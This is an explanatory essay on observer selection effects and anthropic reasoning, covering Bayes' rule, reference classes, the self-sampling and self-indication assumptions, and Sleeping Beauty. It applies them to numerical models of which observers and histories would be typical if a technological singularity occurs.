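# Anthropic reasoning and observer selection effects applied to future technology

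## What is an observer selection effect?

An observer selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence exists only where someone is present to observe it. We observe the universe from a planet where life began, at a time when stars still shine, and in a history where humans have not yet gone extinct. Anthropic reasoning tries to identify such biases and correct for them. Cosmologists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and philosophers and statisticians have since applied it to how long our species will last, how many people will ever live, and whether technology is about to transform civilisation. These arguments draw very large conclusions from the mere fact that we exist, often in a few lines, so their methods deserve careful examination.

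### From telephone polls to observers

A telephone poll doesn't measure the opinions of people who have no telephone. The statistician Radford Neal (2006) begins *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* with this example. The best-known historical case is similar. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by a wide margin, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains that the magazine had taken the addresses for its mail survey mainly from telephone books and car registries. In the Depression the poor, who favoured Roosevelt especially strongly, often had neither a phone nor a car. Many people also failed to reply, which made the error worse. George Gallup predicted the result correctly with a sample a thousandth of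 the size, so the magazine's error didn't come from having too little data.

Sometimes the cases missing from the data are the most informative. During the Second World War, analysts counted bullet holes on returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting it where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Anders Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* lists this with several related everyday biases.

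In Wald's problem, people at the airfield knew how many planes had left. Selection is harder to correct for when the filter is the observer's own existence. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but this doesn't show that it evolves on most planets like Earth. However rarely it evolves, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did, or descends from people who lived on one. Bostrom uses a thought experiment to show that the small sample isn't the problem. Suppose we could ask every intelligent being in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet. All would answer yes, but we wouldn't learn how easily it arises unless we also knew how many had replied and how many planets there were.

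Our existence fails to distinguish between the two hypotheses only if both make it likely that intelligent life would arise *somewhere*. If a theory makes life so improbable that we would expect the whole universe to be empty, our existence is evidence against it.

### Carter's weak principle

The term "anthropic" comes from the cosmologist Brandon Carter's *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974). His weak anthropic principle holds that our position in space and time must be special in at least one respect, which is that observers like us can exist there. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter and McCrea, 1983) describes the original idea as a warning to theorists that they risk misinterpreting astronomical observations if they forget the biological restrictions under which they make them.

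Carter's main illustration was a numerical coincidence. In units that set the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant equal to one, the age of the universe is around 10^60. The number of protons and neutrons in a star is the same, within a few powers of ten. Paul Dirac and others had taken matches like this as a sign of new physics, such as gravity that changes with time. Robert Dicke pointed out in 1961 that the lifetime of an ordinary star depends on the same number. The heavy elements that life seems to need had not yet formed when the universe was much younger than one stellar lifetime, and few stars will still be producing energy when it is much older. Anyone who measures the age of the universe will therefore probably find that it is roughly the lifetime of a star, so the coincidence doesn't require a new physical law.

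Critics have called the principle a tautology, and the philosopher John Leslie reads it as one, since it states that observers find themselves only where observers are possible. Leslie replies, in a passage Bostrom quotes in *Anthropic Principles*, that a tautology can still help explain something. If three groups of four lions went into a wood and eleven lions came out, the fact that three fours make twelve helps explain why the wood is dangerous. In Dicke's case, most of the explanation comes from the physics of stars, and the principle is used to determine where to apply that physics.

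Carter also stated a strong principle, which he thought more questionable, that the universe, including its fundamental constants, must be such as to admit observers at some stage. The principle is harmless if "must" only means that our existence implies this about the universe we are in. If it means that no other kind of universe could have existed, the principle is a metaphysical claim and needs its own argument. The physicist Frank Tipler later proposed that intelligent life must evolve somewhere in any physically realistic universe. With John Barrow, he also put forward a "final" principle that intelligent information-processing, once it appears, never dies out. If true, this would be a remarkable assurance about the future of technology, but Bostrom calls it pure speculation. He is right, because a selection effect on what we can observe does not cause observers to exist or survive.

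The word "anthropic" has also caused some confusion, because the reasoning applies to observers of any kind, not only humans. Carter meant it to include extraterrestrial and non-human future civilisations, and he later regretted the name.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The arguments about the future need more than a warning. They need to say how far a piece of evidence should move us, and for that they use probability in the sense of degree of belief. Neal speaks of *justified* degrees of belief: they depend on the information a person has, and they must follow from correct reasoning rather than whim. The degree of belief in a hypothesis H before some evidence E arrives is the prior, P(H). The degree of belief afterwards is the posterior, P(H | E), read "the probability of H given E". Bayes' rule connects them:

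P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses being considered, weighted by their priors. Moving from prior to posterior in this way is called conditioning. It means keeping only the cases in which the evidence is true and recomputing the probabilities among them.

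Two hypotheses each have a prior probability of 1/2. Intelligent life arises on one in ten Earth-like planets under the first hypothesis and on one in a thousand under the second. A probe lands on a randomly chosen Earth-like planet and finds intelligent life. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis is then (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 0.99.

Without the probe, the evidence is only that somebody, somewhere, lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. If there are N suitable planets and each has a chance ε of producing intelligent life, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With 10,000 planets this exceeds 0.9999 on both hypotheses, so the likelihoods are practically equal and the posterior stays at 1/2. With only 100 planets, Bostrom's proviso is not met. The probability is still almost 1 on the first hypothesis but about 0.095 on the second,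 so the posterior of the first rises to 0.91.

Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White dispute the second calculation. They have argued that the relevant evidence is that life arose on *this* planet, the particular one we live on. The probability of that is one in ten on the first hypothesis and one in a thousand on the second, so the calculation is the same as for the probe. Bostrom rejects this reading. Both sides can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree, because they differ over what the evidence is, and in particular over whether words like "this" and "I" add anything to it.

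### Self-locating belief and the reference class

A self-locating belief is a belief about who one is, where one is, or what time it is. The standard example in philosophy is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac invented by John Perry, who is lost in the library at Stanford. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Even if he kept reading until he knew every fact about the world, he would still not know that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on floor six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares him to someone who has a complete map but cannot place the "you are here" arrow.

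Self-locating beliefs fit awkwardly with Bayes' rule. A professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not noon has to give up that certainty half an hour later, but ordinary conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most specialists now agree that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented for these beliefs, but they disagree about how. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that self-locating beliefs help explain action at all. Even if they are right, anthropic arguments can still work, because these arguments require only that a person can be unsure of their own position and can treat it as evidence.

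A simple example shows how one's position can serve as evidence. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine Alice, who comes from Wales but has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She knows from books that Wales and the United States exist, but has never learned how many people live in either. At first she treats every possible Welsh share of the two countries' combined population as equally likely, so the probability that Wales is the larger is 1/2. She then takes into account that she was born in Wales, which is more likely the larger the Welsh share is. Weighting each possible share in proportion to its size raises the probability to 3/4. Wales is actually the smaller country, and population figures would easily outweigh the weak evidence of one birth. No such figures are available for questions about the whole of human history or life across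 the universe.

Alice has treated herself as a random draw from the people of two countries, and that population is her reference class. The choice of reference class can change the answer. Suppose two theories are equally probable beforehand. Under the first, the only intelligent beings are 100 humans, and under the second there are also 900 aliens. You find that you are human. If your reference class is humans, this was certain under both theories, so it doesn't favor either one. If your reference class is all intelligent beings, the probability of being human was 1 under the first theory and 1/10 under the second, so the probability of the first theory rises from 1/2 to 10/11.

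Bostrom likens choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, about which reasonable people may differ. Neal objects that a prior at least expresses a belief about the world, whereas a decision to count aliens as "one of us" does not, and should not affect our estimate of how many aliens there are. That seems right, but Brewer and colleagues think the difficulty is smaller than it looks. They argue that the choice does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class containing only humans is plainly too small for a question about aliens, but it is harder to say whether there is always an agreed class that is large enough.

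A more basic objection is that nobody sampled us from a population, as a pollster samples people from a list using a set procedure. *Antropocentric Bias*, a paper that opposes the whole approach, argues that anthropic methods fail to connect with the selection effects that statisticians study. Brewer and colleagues reply that talk of sampling doesn't require an actual random draw. A contestant facing three closed doors, one with a prize behind it, can give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone placed the prize at random. This reply supports equal probabilities where we have no reason to favour one position over another, but it leaves open which positions to include.

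The same gap explains why "typical" means nothing by itself. In Sandberg's example, you repeatedly choose at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. Half of your visits are to the slow queue, but you spend two-thirds of your waiting time there, so the slow queue is typical of your minutes of waiting but not of your visits. Anyone who calls our century, our species or our technology typical or untypical has to name the set and what they are counting, whether lives, years, moments of experience or whole civilisations.

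### Three meanings of "singularity"

Most of these arguments centre on a technological singularity, a change in which technology, usually through machine intelligence, transforms civilisation far faster than before. Writers use the word in at least three ways.

The oldest idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), whose *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea its present name in *The coming technological Singularity* and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He compared the change with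 the rise of human life on Earth.

One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence was to link people and computers so closely that the users themselves would count as superhuman. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil similarly describes the singularity itself as the merger of human thought with its own technology. This differs considerably from Good's account for anthropic reasoning, because Kurzweil's later observers are continuous with us and it is natural to put them in our reference class. Good's machines might be a different sort of observer, or might not be observers at all.

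The economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a jump in the rate of economic growth on the scale of those that came with farming and industry. This definition requires no claim about superhuman minds. It also makes the next singularity one of a short series, so we can ask how much of history, or how many lives, fall close to such a jump.

### Whether it happens, and where we stand

On any of these definitions, it is easy to confuse learning that a singularity happens at some point in one's history with learning whether one lives before, during or after it. The first is a fact about what the world is like, while the second is about one's own position in it.

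Imagine two histories that are initially equally probable. The quiet history has ten generations and no singularity. The other has a singularity after the tenth generation, followed by ninety more generations. A person who learns that their history contains a singularity can rule out the quiet history, but does not know which of the hundred generations is theirs. A person who learns instead that they belong to one of the first ten generations can rule out the ninety later generations, but neither history. If a singularity means an intelligence explosion or a merger with machines, people alive now are in much the same situation as the second person, because they know roughly where they are in history but not what comes next. Anyone living in the quiet history was bound to find themselves early, and the two best-known rules for reasoning from one's own existence, the self-sampling assumption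 and the self-indication assumption, disagree about whether learning that one is early therefore makes the quiet history more probable.

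## If a singularity happens, which observers and histories are typical?

We can answer much of this question by counting, before choosing between those two rules. Suppose 1,000 histories are alike up to a decision point, by which time 100 billion people have lived in each. In 100 of them a singularity follows, and 10 trillion more people live in each. The other 900 are quiet, meaning that they have no singularity, and only 100 billion more people live in each before it ends. Assume for now that all 1,000 histories really happen, so that every percentage is a share of real people or real histories, not a degree of belief.

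| People, in trillions | 100 singularity histories | 900 quiet histories | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision point | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After it | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Total | 1,010 | 180 | 1,190 |

### Counting the people

Singularity histories are 10% of the 1,000 histories but contain about 85% of the people (1,010 trillion out of 1,190 trillion), because each has 10.1 trillion people and each quiet history has only 200 billion. The most common kind of history is quiet, but most people live in a singularity history, after the event. The average population of 1.19 trillion per history doesn't help decide which of these is "typical", because no history has a population near that.

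This can happen even if singularities are rare. If a fraction f of the histories have one, they contain half of all people when f × 10.1 = (1 − f) × 0.2, which makes f about 0.019, or roughly two histories in a hundred. The physicist Ken Olum applied similar reasoning to the whole universe in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004; abstract in the *Preprint archive* of anthropic-principle.com). In an infinite universe some civilisations will have spread across their galaxies, and Olum argues that most observers belong to them unless the proportion of such civilisations is "unreasonably tiny". It troubled him that we don't find ourselves in such a civilisation. But the count alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because every large civilisation has early members, and they are always a small part of it.

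In the model, about 1% of the people in singularity histories live before the singularity, or 100 billion of the 10.1 trillion people in each such history. This is easy to confuse with the share of people living before a decision point, across all histories, who have a singularity ahead of them. That share is 10%, or 10 trillion of 100 trillion people. Bayes' rule converts the 1% into the 10%: 0.0099 × 0.849 / 0.084 = 0.10, where 0.849 is the share of all people who are in singularity histories and 0.084 is the share of all people who live before a decision point.

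The size of the future affects only the 1%. If 10 quadrillion people live after each singularity instead of 10 trillion, the 1% falls to 0.001%, but the 10% stays the same because it counts only early people. The 10% matches the share of histories with a singularity because every history has the same number of early people. If singularities tended to come sooner, after 50 billion lives instead of 100 billion, singularity histories would contain 5 trillion of the 95 trillion early people, or about 5%.

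Suppose also that 7 billion people are alive when a singularity happens. They are 7% of everyone who has lived by then and 0.07% of everyone who ever lives in that history. They could estimate the first figure from past populations, but they couldn't check the second, because it depends on how many people are born later.

People alive today know that they were born before any singularity, and the model's figure for people in that position is 10%. But our history may be the only one that exists, and the other 999 may be only possibilities. If so, whether a person should adopt 10% as their degree of belief depends on the disputed rules.

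### Lives, experience and calendar time

So far each life has counted once, regardless of its length. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, weighted lives by their length instead. They multiplied the estimated births in each of twelve periods by the life expectancy of the time, which gave a total of 3.7 trillion years. On their figures, people now alive are 6.7% of everyone ever born but account for 15% of the years, because they live much longer than most of their ancestors did. The 15% includes years they have yet to live, and William MacAskill notes in *What We Owe the Future*, for which Fabiano and Clare did this research, that the share is closer to 6% if we count only the years they have already lived.

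To see how the choice of unit affects the model, suppose that people live 30 years on average before the decision point and 90 years after it. Using calendar time also requires assuming a number of births per year. The main scenario in Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) has a stable population of 11 billion and a life expectancy of 88 years, which means 125 million births a year. At that rate, 10 trillion births take 80,000 years and 100 billion take 800 years. Our species is very roughly 200,000 years old.

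| Unit counted | Share that belongs to singularity histories | Share of a singularity history that comes before the event |
|---|---|---|
| Histories | 10% | not applicable |
| Lives | 85% | 1% |
| Years of experience | 89% | 0.3% |
| Calendar years | 13% | 71% |

Calendar years reverse the picture. A randomly chosen year in a singularity history probably falls before the event, at a time when hardly anybody was alive. The human past is already like this: according to Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), Palaeolithic hunter-gatherers account for 95% of human history by time but only about 5% of the people. (If the population after a singularity were much larger than 11 billion, the 10 trillion lives would take less time and the 71% would be higher still.)

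The share of early people who have a singularity ahead of them stays at 10% on any of these measures, because the histories are alike until the decision point.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that even years are too crude. Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, follows Nick Bostrom in counting observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience, because we can't predict how long future observers will live or how fast they will process information. He writes the total for a civilisation as

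Θ = ∫ N(t) ⟨σ(t)⟩ dt

where N(t) is the number of observers at time t, ⟨σ(t)⟩ is the average density of their observer-moments, and the integral runs over the civilisation's lifetime. If everyone begins to think twice as fast, σ doubles and N stays the same.

Ćirković's best example is a civilisation that achieves immortality and stops having children. Suppose the 7 billion people alive at the singularity do this and live for another million years. Nobody is born after the event, so every life in that history began before it, just as if humanity had gone extinct at that point. Yet these people have 7,000 trillion years of experience after the singularity, compared with the 3 trillion that humanity had before it, so more than 99.9% of the experience comes afterwards.

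Anyone who counts moments must decide how much weight to give each one. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, lets the weight vary, so that a fully awake adult might get more than a sleeper, and an insect a very small amount instead of none. His reason is that a fertilised egg is not an observer and an adult is, but there is no sharp line between them. The length of a moment makes no difference, because anyone who cuts the moments in half can halve their weights too. This approach is more flexible than a yes-or-no test for being an observer, but nobody knows how to measure the weights, and a person with enough freedom in choosing them could make almost any part of history typical.

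### How many people have already lived?

The model's figure of 100 billion early people is close to the usual estimate of births so far. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the total at about 117 billion by 2022, with 6.8% of them alive in that year. Its demographers began with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumed constant growth between benchmark dates, and applied a birth rate to each period. No demographic data exist for more than 99% of the time humans have existed. About 46 billion of the births, or two-fifths, fall between 8000 BCE and 1 CE.

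The weak point is the birth rate for those early periods, which they set at 80 per 1,000 people a year. In a population that is hardly growing, the birth rate is roughly one divided by life expectancy, so 80 per 1,000 implies lives of about twelve years. Random Lives, an anonymous personal website, uses 24 years for farming societies, because its author could find no documented population that lasted with a life expectancy as low as twelve. It estimates 66 billion births, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion, which means nearly 13% of all humans ever born are alive today. Its Palaeolithic population figures are weak, because the author had help from the AI model Claude and admits that it "mostly guessed", but that whole era contributes only about 3 billion births. Fabiano and Clare also object that the implied life expectancy is too low, citing averages of over 30 years among hunter-gatherers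 and 28 in ancient Greece and Rome.

The complaint also affects Fabiano and Clare's own count of the years people have lived. That total depends only on how many people were alive at each time, not on how many births sustained the population. They combined the Bureau's births, which assume very short lives, with much longer life expectancies, and this inflates the number of years lived in the past. When they used the life expectancy that the births imply, the total fell to 2.5 trillion years and the share lived by people now alive rose from 15% to 22%. They think such short lives are implausible, but the 22% is at least consistent with the Bureau's population figures.

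Estimates of how many people have ever lived also depend on the arithmetic. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* reports two calculations that use the same older set of populations and life expectancies, starting 50,000 years ago. Fitting an exponential curve to each period gives about 93 billion births. A simpler method, devised by a group of German school pupils, averages the populations at the start and end of each period and gives more than 140 billion. The curve is better if growth was roughly exponential, because an exponentially growing population stays near its starting size for most of a long period.

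Fabiano and Clare regard anything from 50 to 150 billion early people as plausible, and the model isn't sensitive to the choice. With 50 billion, singularity histories contain 88% of everyone, and with 150 billion they contain 82%. The share of people in a singularity history who live before the event ranges from 0.5% to 1.5%.

### How many people are still to come?

Estimates of the future population matter far more, and they differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) multiplies the expected duration of several possible futures by the number of people each could support. The smallest result, 10 trillion lives, is the model's estimate for the future after a singularity. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another 1,000 centuries, with about 10 billion lives in each. A million years on Earth, roughly the lifespan of a mammalian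 species, gives 100 trillion.

Some of Newberry's larger figures count digital persons, meaning successors of ours who run on computers and matter morally as people do. If each used about as much power as a human brain, one per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface would support roughly 140 trillion of them at once. Over a million years, that gives 10^18 lives. Settling the Solar System gives 10^27 biological lives, and filling the reachable universe with digital persons gives 10^54. If 10^18 people live after a singularity, those who lived before it are one in ten million. Histories with a singularity then contain most of the people, even if only one history in a million has one.

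These numbers describe how many lives there would be if populations grew to fill the available room, which may not happen. Newberry points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of settling the Solar System adds 10^21 lives to the expected total. But at those odds, the settlement never happens in 999,999 out of a million histories, so the expected population is far larger than the population of a typical history.

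A more serious problem for the 85% figure is that future populations of 10 trillion or 100 trillion don't require a singularity. Our World in Data gets 100 trillion births by assuming a constant population of 11 billion for 800,000 years, and 9.1 trillion if the population is one billion. Suppose the model's 900 quiet histories each had 100 trillion later people, while the singularity histories kept their 10 trillion. Singularity histories would then contain about 1% of all people instead of 85%. So the claim that most people live in a history with a singularity depends on assuming that a singularity makes the future population much larger, when it might instead make it smaller, for instance by killing everyone.

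Demographers have described quiet futures with fewer than 100 billion later people. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) covers what happens if fertility worldwide settles below the replacement level, the number of children per woman that keeps a population steady. In scenarios based on the present fertility rates of East Asia, the United States and Mexico, the population peaks this century and then shrinks quickly. Only about 26 billion more births would occur, so four-fifths of all the people who will ever live would already have been born. If each quiet history has 26 billion later people instead of 100 billion, the share of all people who are in singularity histories rises to 90%.

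Spears and colleagues stress that these are conditional projections, not forecasts. *Depopulation and longtermism*, a summary of a book chapter that Spears co-wrote, makes the bolder claim that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves. That could be true for a century or two without being true forever, however. In one of the rebound scenarios, fertility starts to return to replacement in 2125 and the population settles at about 8 billion. Spears and colleagues assume a life expectancy of 100 years, which implies 80 million births a year, so the model's 100 billion births would take 1,250 years. A quiet history therefore matches the model's size only if humanity dies out or dwindles within a few thousand years, and the 85% would be lower for readers who expect a longer quiet future.

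All these shares also require finite totals. Gunter, who thinks that the universe is most likely infinite, compares the problem to fishing. Catching a large fish in an ordinary lake is some evidence that most of its fish are large. If the lake contains infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones, the fraction that are large is undefined, and it is unclear what you can infer from your catch. The same problem arises for people living before and after singularities. You could list one early person, then one late person, and so on without running out of either, which would suggest that half of them are early. You could equally well list 99 late people for each early one. Gunter proposes ways of repairing the calculation, but each needs a further principle for comparing infinite populations.

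### Which histories reach a singularity?

The model's figure of 100 histories with a singularity was an assumption. In reality, some kinds of history would presumably be more likely than others to reach a singularity, so the histories that reach one would not be a representative sample of all histories.

Suppose that a singularity requires a civilisation to survive five dangerous transitions, and that the chance of surviving each is 80%, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Of 1,000 histories, 800 survive the first transition, 640 the second, 512 the third, 410 the fourth and 328 the fifth. An outsider with records of every history would count roughly 3,360 attempts and 2,690 successes, and would correctly put the survival rate at 80%. Anyone looking back from one of the 328 surviving histories would find five attempts and five successes. They would find the same if the true rate were 50%,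 although only about 31 of the 1,000 histories would then have survived. How far such a record is evidence of safety depends on what else the survivors know.

In this example, the survivors were only lucky, so 80% of them would pass a sixth transition. The result changes if histories have lasting traits. If half are cautious, with a 95% chance of passing each transition, and half are reckless, with a 65% chance, the average chance at the first transition is still 80%. But about 77% of the cautious histories pass all five transitions and only 12% of the reckless ones do, so 87% of the survivors are cautious, and 91% of all survivors would pass a sixth. Conditioning on success therefore selects for both luck and ability, and a clean record alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

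Fast growth is similarly overrepresented among histories that reach a singularity by a given date. If 500 histories grow fast and 500 grow slowly, and 90% of the fast ones but only 10% of the slow ones reach a singularity within a century, then 450 fast histories and 50 slow ones reach it, so 90% of those that do are fast. The two 90% figures match only because fast and slow histories are equally common. If only 100 of the 1,000 histories were fast, 90 fast and 90 slow ones would reach a singularity within the century, so half of those that did would be slow.

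The deadline also affects which histories are selected. If there are 500 histories of each kind, and the same chances apply afresh in every century to those that have not yet had a singularity, fast histories make up 90% of those that have one within one century, 84% within two and 61% within ten. The share falls because nearly all the fast histories reach a singularity early, while slow ones continue to reach it later. A person who learns only that their history contains a singularity at some point therefore has much less reason to think it is a fast one than a person who learns that the singularity comes soon.

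The 90% share of fast histories among successful ones is a selection effect, and it doesn't show that speed brought any of them to a singularity. Faster growth might have helped by paying for more research. But the counts would be the same if a third factor, such as a large educated population, produced both fast growth and singularities, and growth itself had no effect. Speeding up a slow history without changing that factor would then leave its chance of a singularity within the century at 10%.

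## How do the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions differ?

Counting gives the share of people or histories that have some feature. We need a rule to turn that share into a degree of belief about our own position, and most of the debate concerns two rules, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption. Bostrom named both in *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. For each hypothesis, the likelihood you use in Bayes' rule is the share of observers in that class who would have your evidence if the hypothesis were true. SSA does not adjust a hypothesis's prior probability for the number of observers it implies.

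Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the usual version, you multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the number of observers it implies, then rescale the results to add up to one. You still need SSA's sampling step to work out which of those observers you are likely to be. So in practice, people use "SIA" for both assumptions together and "SSA" for the sampling step without the extra weighting by number of observers.

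### One coin and two rooms

A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two people, one in room 1 and one in room 2. Everyone knows the set-up, but at first it is too dark to see the room numbers. Bostrom calls his version of this case Incubator, and distinguishes the people by beard colour instead of room number.

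Suppose you are one of these people. Under SSA, tails has a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and somebody exists either way. If the coin landed tails, you are equally likely to be in either room. Under SIA, tails gets double weight because it implies twice as many people, so its probability is 2/3.

| Rule | Heads, room 1 | Tails, room 1 | Tails, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
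| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The lights come on and you see that you are in room 1. You can rule out the last column and rescale the other two. Under SSA, the probability of heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3. Under SIA, the two remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

Bostrom shows that you cannot answer 1/2 both before and after the lights come on without violating ordinary conditioning, even though the coin is fair. If you had seen the number 2, you would have known that the coin landed tails, so seeing the number 1 must make tails at least slightly less likely. You will therefore end up favouring heads if you start at 1/2, and you can end at 1/2 only if you favoured tails before the lights came on.

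The same arithmetic works for larger numbers. Under SIA, a hypothesis with *n* observers gains a factor of *n* when you take your existence into account and loses a factor of *n* when you learn your exact place among them, so the two cancel. Under SSA, only the loss applies, so learning that you are early makes small populations more likely. The doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that relatively few people are still to come, relies on this shift.

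The model of 1,000 histories in the previous section shows how large the shift can be. Suppose only one of those histories exists, it has a 10% prior chance of containing a singularity, and you live before the decision point. Under SIA, your probability that a singularity lies ahead is 10%, the same as the share we counted. Under SSA, it is about 0.2%, because early people make up half of a quiet history but 1% of a singularity history.

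### Sleeping Beauty

The same fractions appear in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

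Elga argues that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. If she learns that it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers could have waited until Monday night to toss the coin. This means heads-and-Monday is as probable as tails-and-Monday. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are also equally probable, because the two wakings feel the same to her. All three possibilities are therefore equally probable, and only one involves heads.

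David Lewis replied that the answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so in his view she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes. If she then learns that it is Monday, conditioning raises her probability of heads to 2/3. This is awkward if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet, because she now considers a fair coin more likely to land heads than tails.

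"Thirders", who agree with Elga, give the same answers as SIA, and "halfers", who agree with Lewis, give the same answers as SSA, if we count wakings instead of people. The comparison fails if we count people, because Beauty is one person however the coin lands, so SIA does not favor either outcome.

Thirders often appeal to betting. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, there are about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails. If Beauty buys a ticket at every waking that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, she breaks even at about 33 cents. But if the researchers sell her only one ticket per run, she breaks even at 50 cents, so the fair price depends on how often she bets.

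Frequencies in the rooms case seem to favour SIA more clearly. After 1,000 tosses there are about 1,500 people, and two-thirds of them are there because of tails. Among the 1,000 people in a room 1, half are there because of heads. These fractions match SIA's answers before and after the lights come on, respectively. However, if all 1,000 tosses happen in one world, users of SSA sample from the same 1,500 people and reach the same answers. The rules disagree when a single toss determines the total number of people, which is no longer the case when the toss is repeated.

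### The case for SSA

*The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of the same book, presents part of Bostrom's case for SSA. It deals with theories on which the universe is so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 degrees. In a large enough universe, a few observers would measure 2.7 even if the rival theory were true, some because they live in a region with an unusual temperature and others because they are brains that formed by chance with false memories of an experiment. On both theories, *somebody* is practically certain to measure 2.7, so the fact that somebody does can't help us choose between them.

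Under SSA, the evidence is that *we* measure 2.7, and its likelihood is the share of observers who measure that value. This share is large if the temperature is 2.7 and tiny if it is 3.1, so the measurement supports the theory that it is 2.7, which astronomers accept.

Bostrom uses the same reasoning against a proposal that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1895 to explain why our surroundings have low entropy (roughly, why they are highly ordered). Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole is disordered, that chance occasionally produces an ordered region, and that we live in one because life can't exist anywhere else. But chance produces small ordered regions far more often than large ones. If Boltzmann were right, most observers would live in a region barely large enough to support them, and hardly any would see order extending as far as we do. Under SSA, what we see therefore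 counts against his theory, even though it allows for a few observers like us, because it makes it extremely improbable that we would be among them.

These examples are good evidence that we need some kind of sampling step. They don't favour SSA over SIA, because SIA includes the same step.

Bostrom has a separate reason for rejecting the extra weight that SIA gives to hypotheses with more observers. If a messenger picked someone at random from all *possible* observers and found that this person exists, that would be evidence that many of the possible observers are real. Bostrom argues that your own existence is different because only actual observers treat themselves as samples, so you could never have learned that you do not exist.

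Matthew Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, thinks that your existence does resemble the messenger's report. If you think of a particular possible blueberry and then discover that it exists, you have evidence that there are many blueberries. Your own existence puts you in a similar position, since you are bound to find out if you exist.

Bostrom could answer that the blueberry's discoverer might have found that it didn't exist, whereas we couldn't have observed our own absence. But that can't be his whole objection, because he counts our existence against theories on which the universe would probably be empty, and nobody could have observed an empty universe either. As in the dispute over life on "this" planet, the disagreement is about what the evidence is. If it is only that some observer exists, extra observers make no difference once one is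 practically guaranteed, but a larger population might make it more probable that you in particular exist.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known argument against SIA is set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed their search for a fundamental theory to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule out one theory when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. Since the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers, the philosopher says, it is about a trillion times more likely.

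In the rooms case, learning your room number cancelled the weight that SIA gave to tails. That does not happen here, because nobody knows their place in the order of all observers in the universe. The philosopher would also remain confident if the experiment favoured the smaller universe. If the result were a million times more likely in the smaller universe, the philosopher's odds would fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, still in favour of the larger universe.

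The difficulty is greater if one of the theories implies infinitely many observers. SIA then makes that theory certain, as long as its prior probability is above zero. Bostrom objects that whether the universe is infinite is an open scientific question, which nobody can settle by noticing that they exist.

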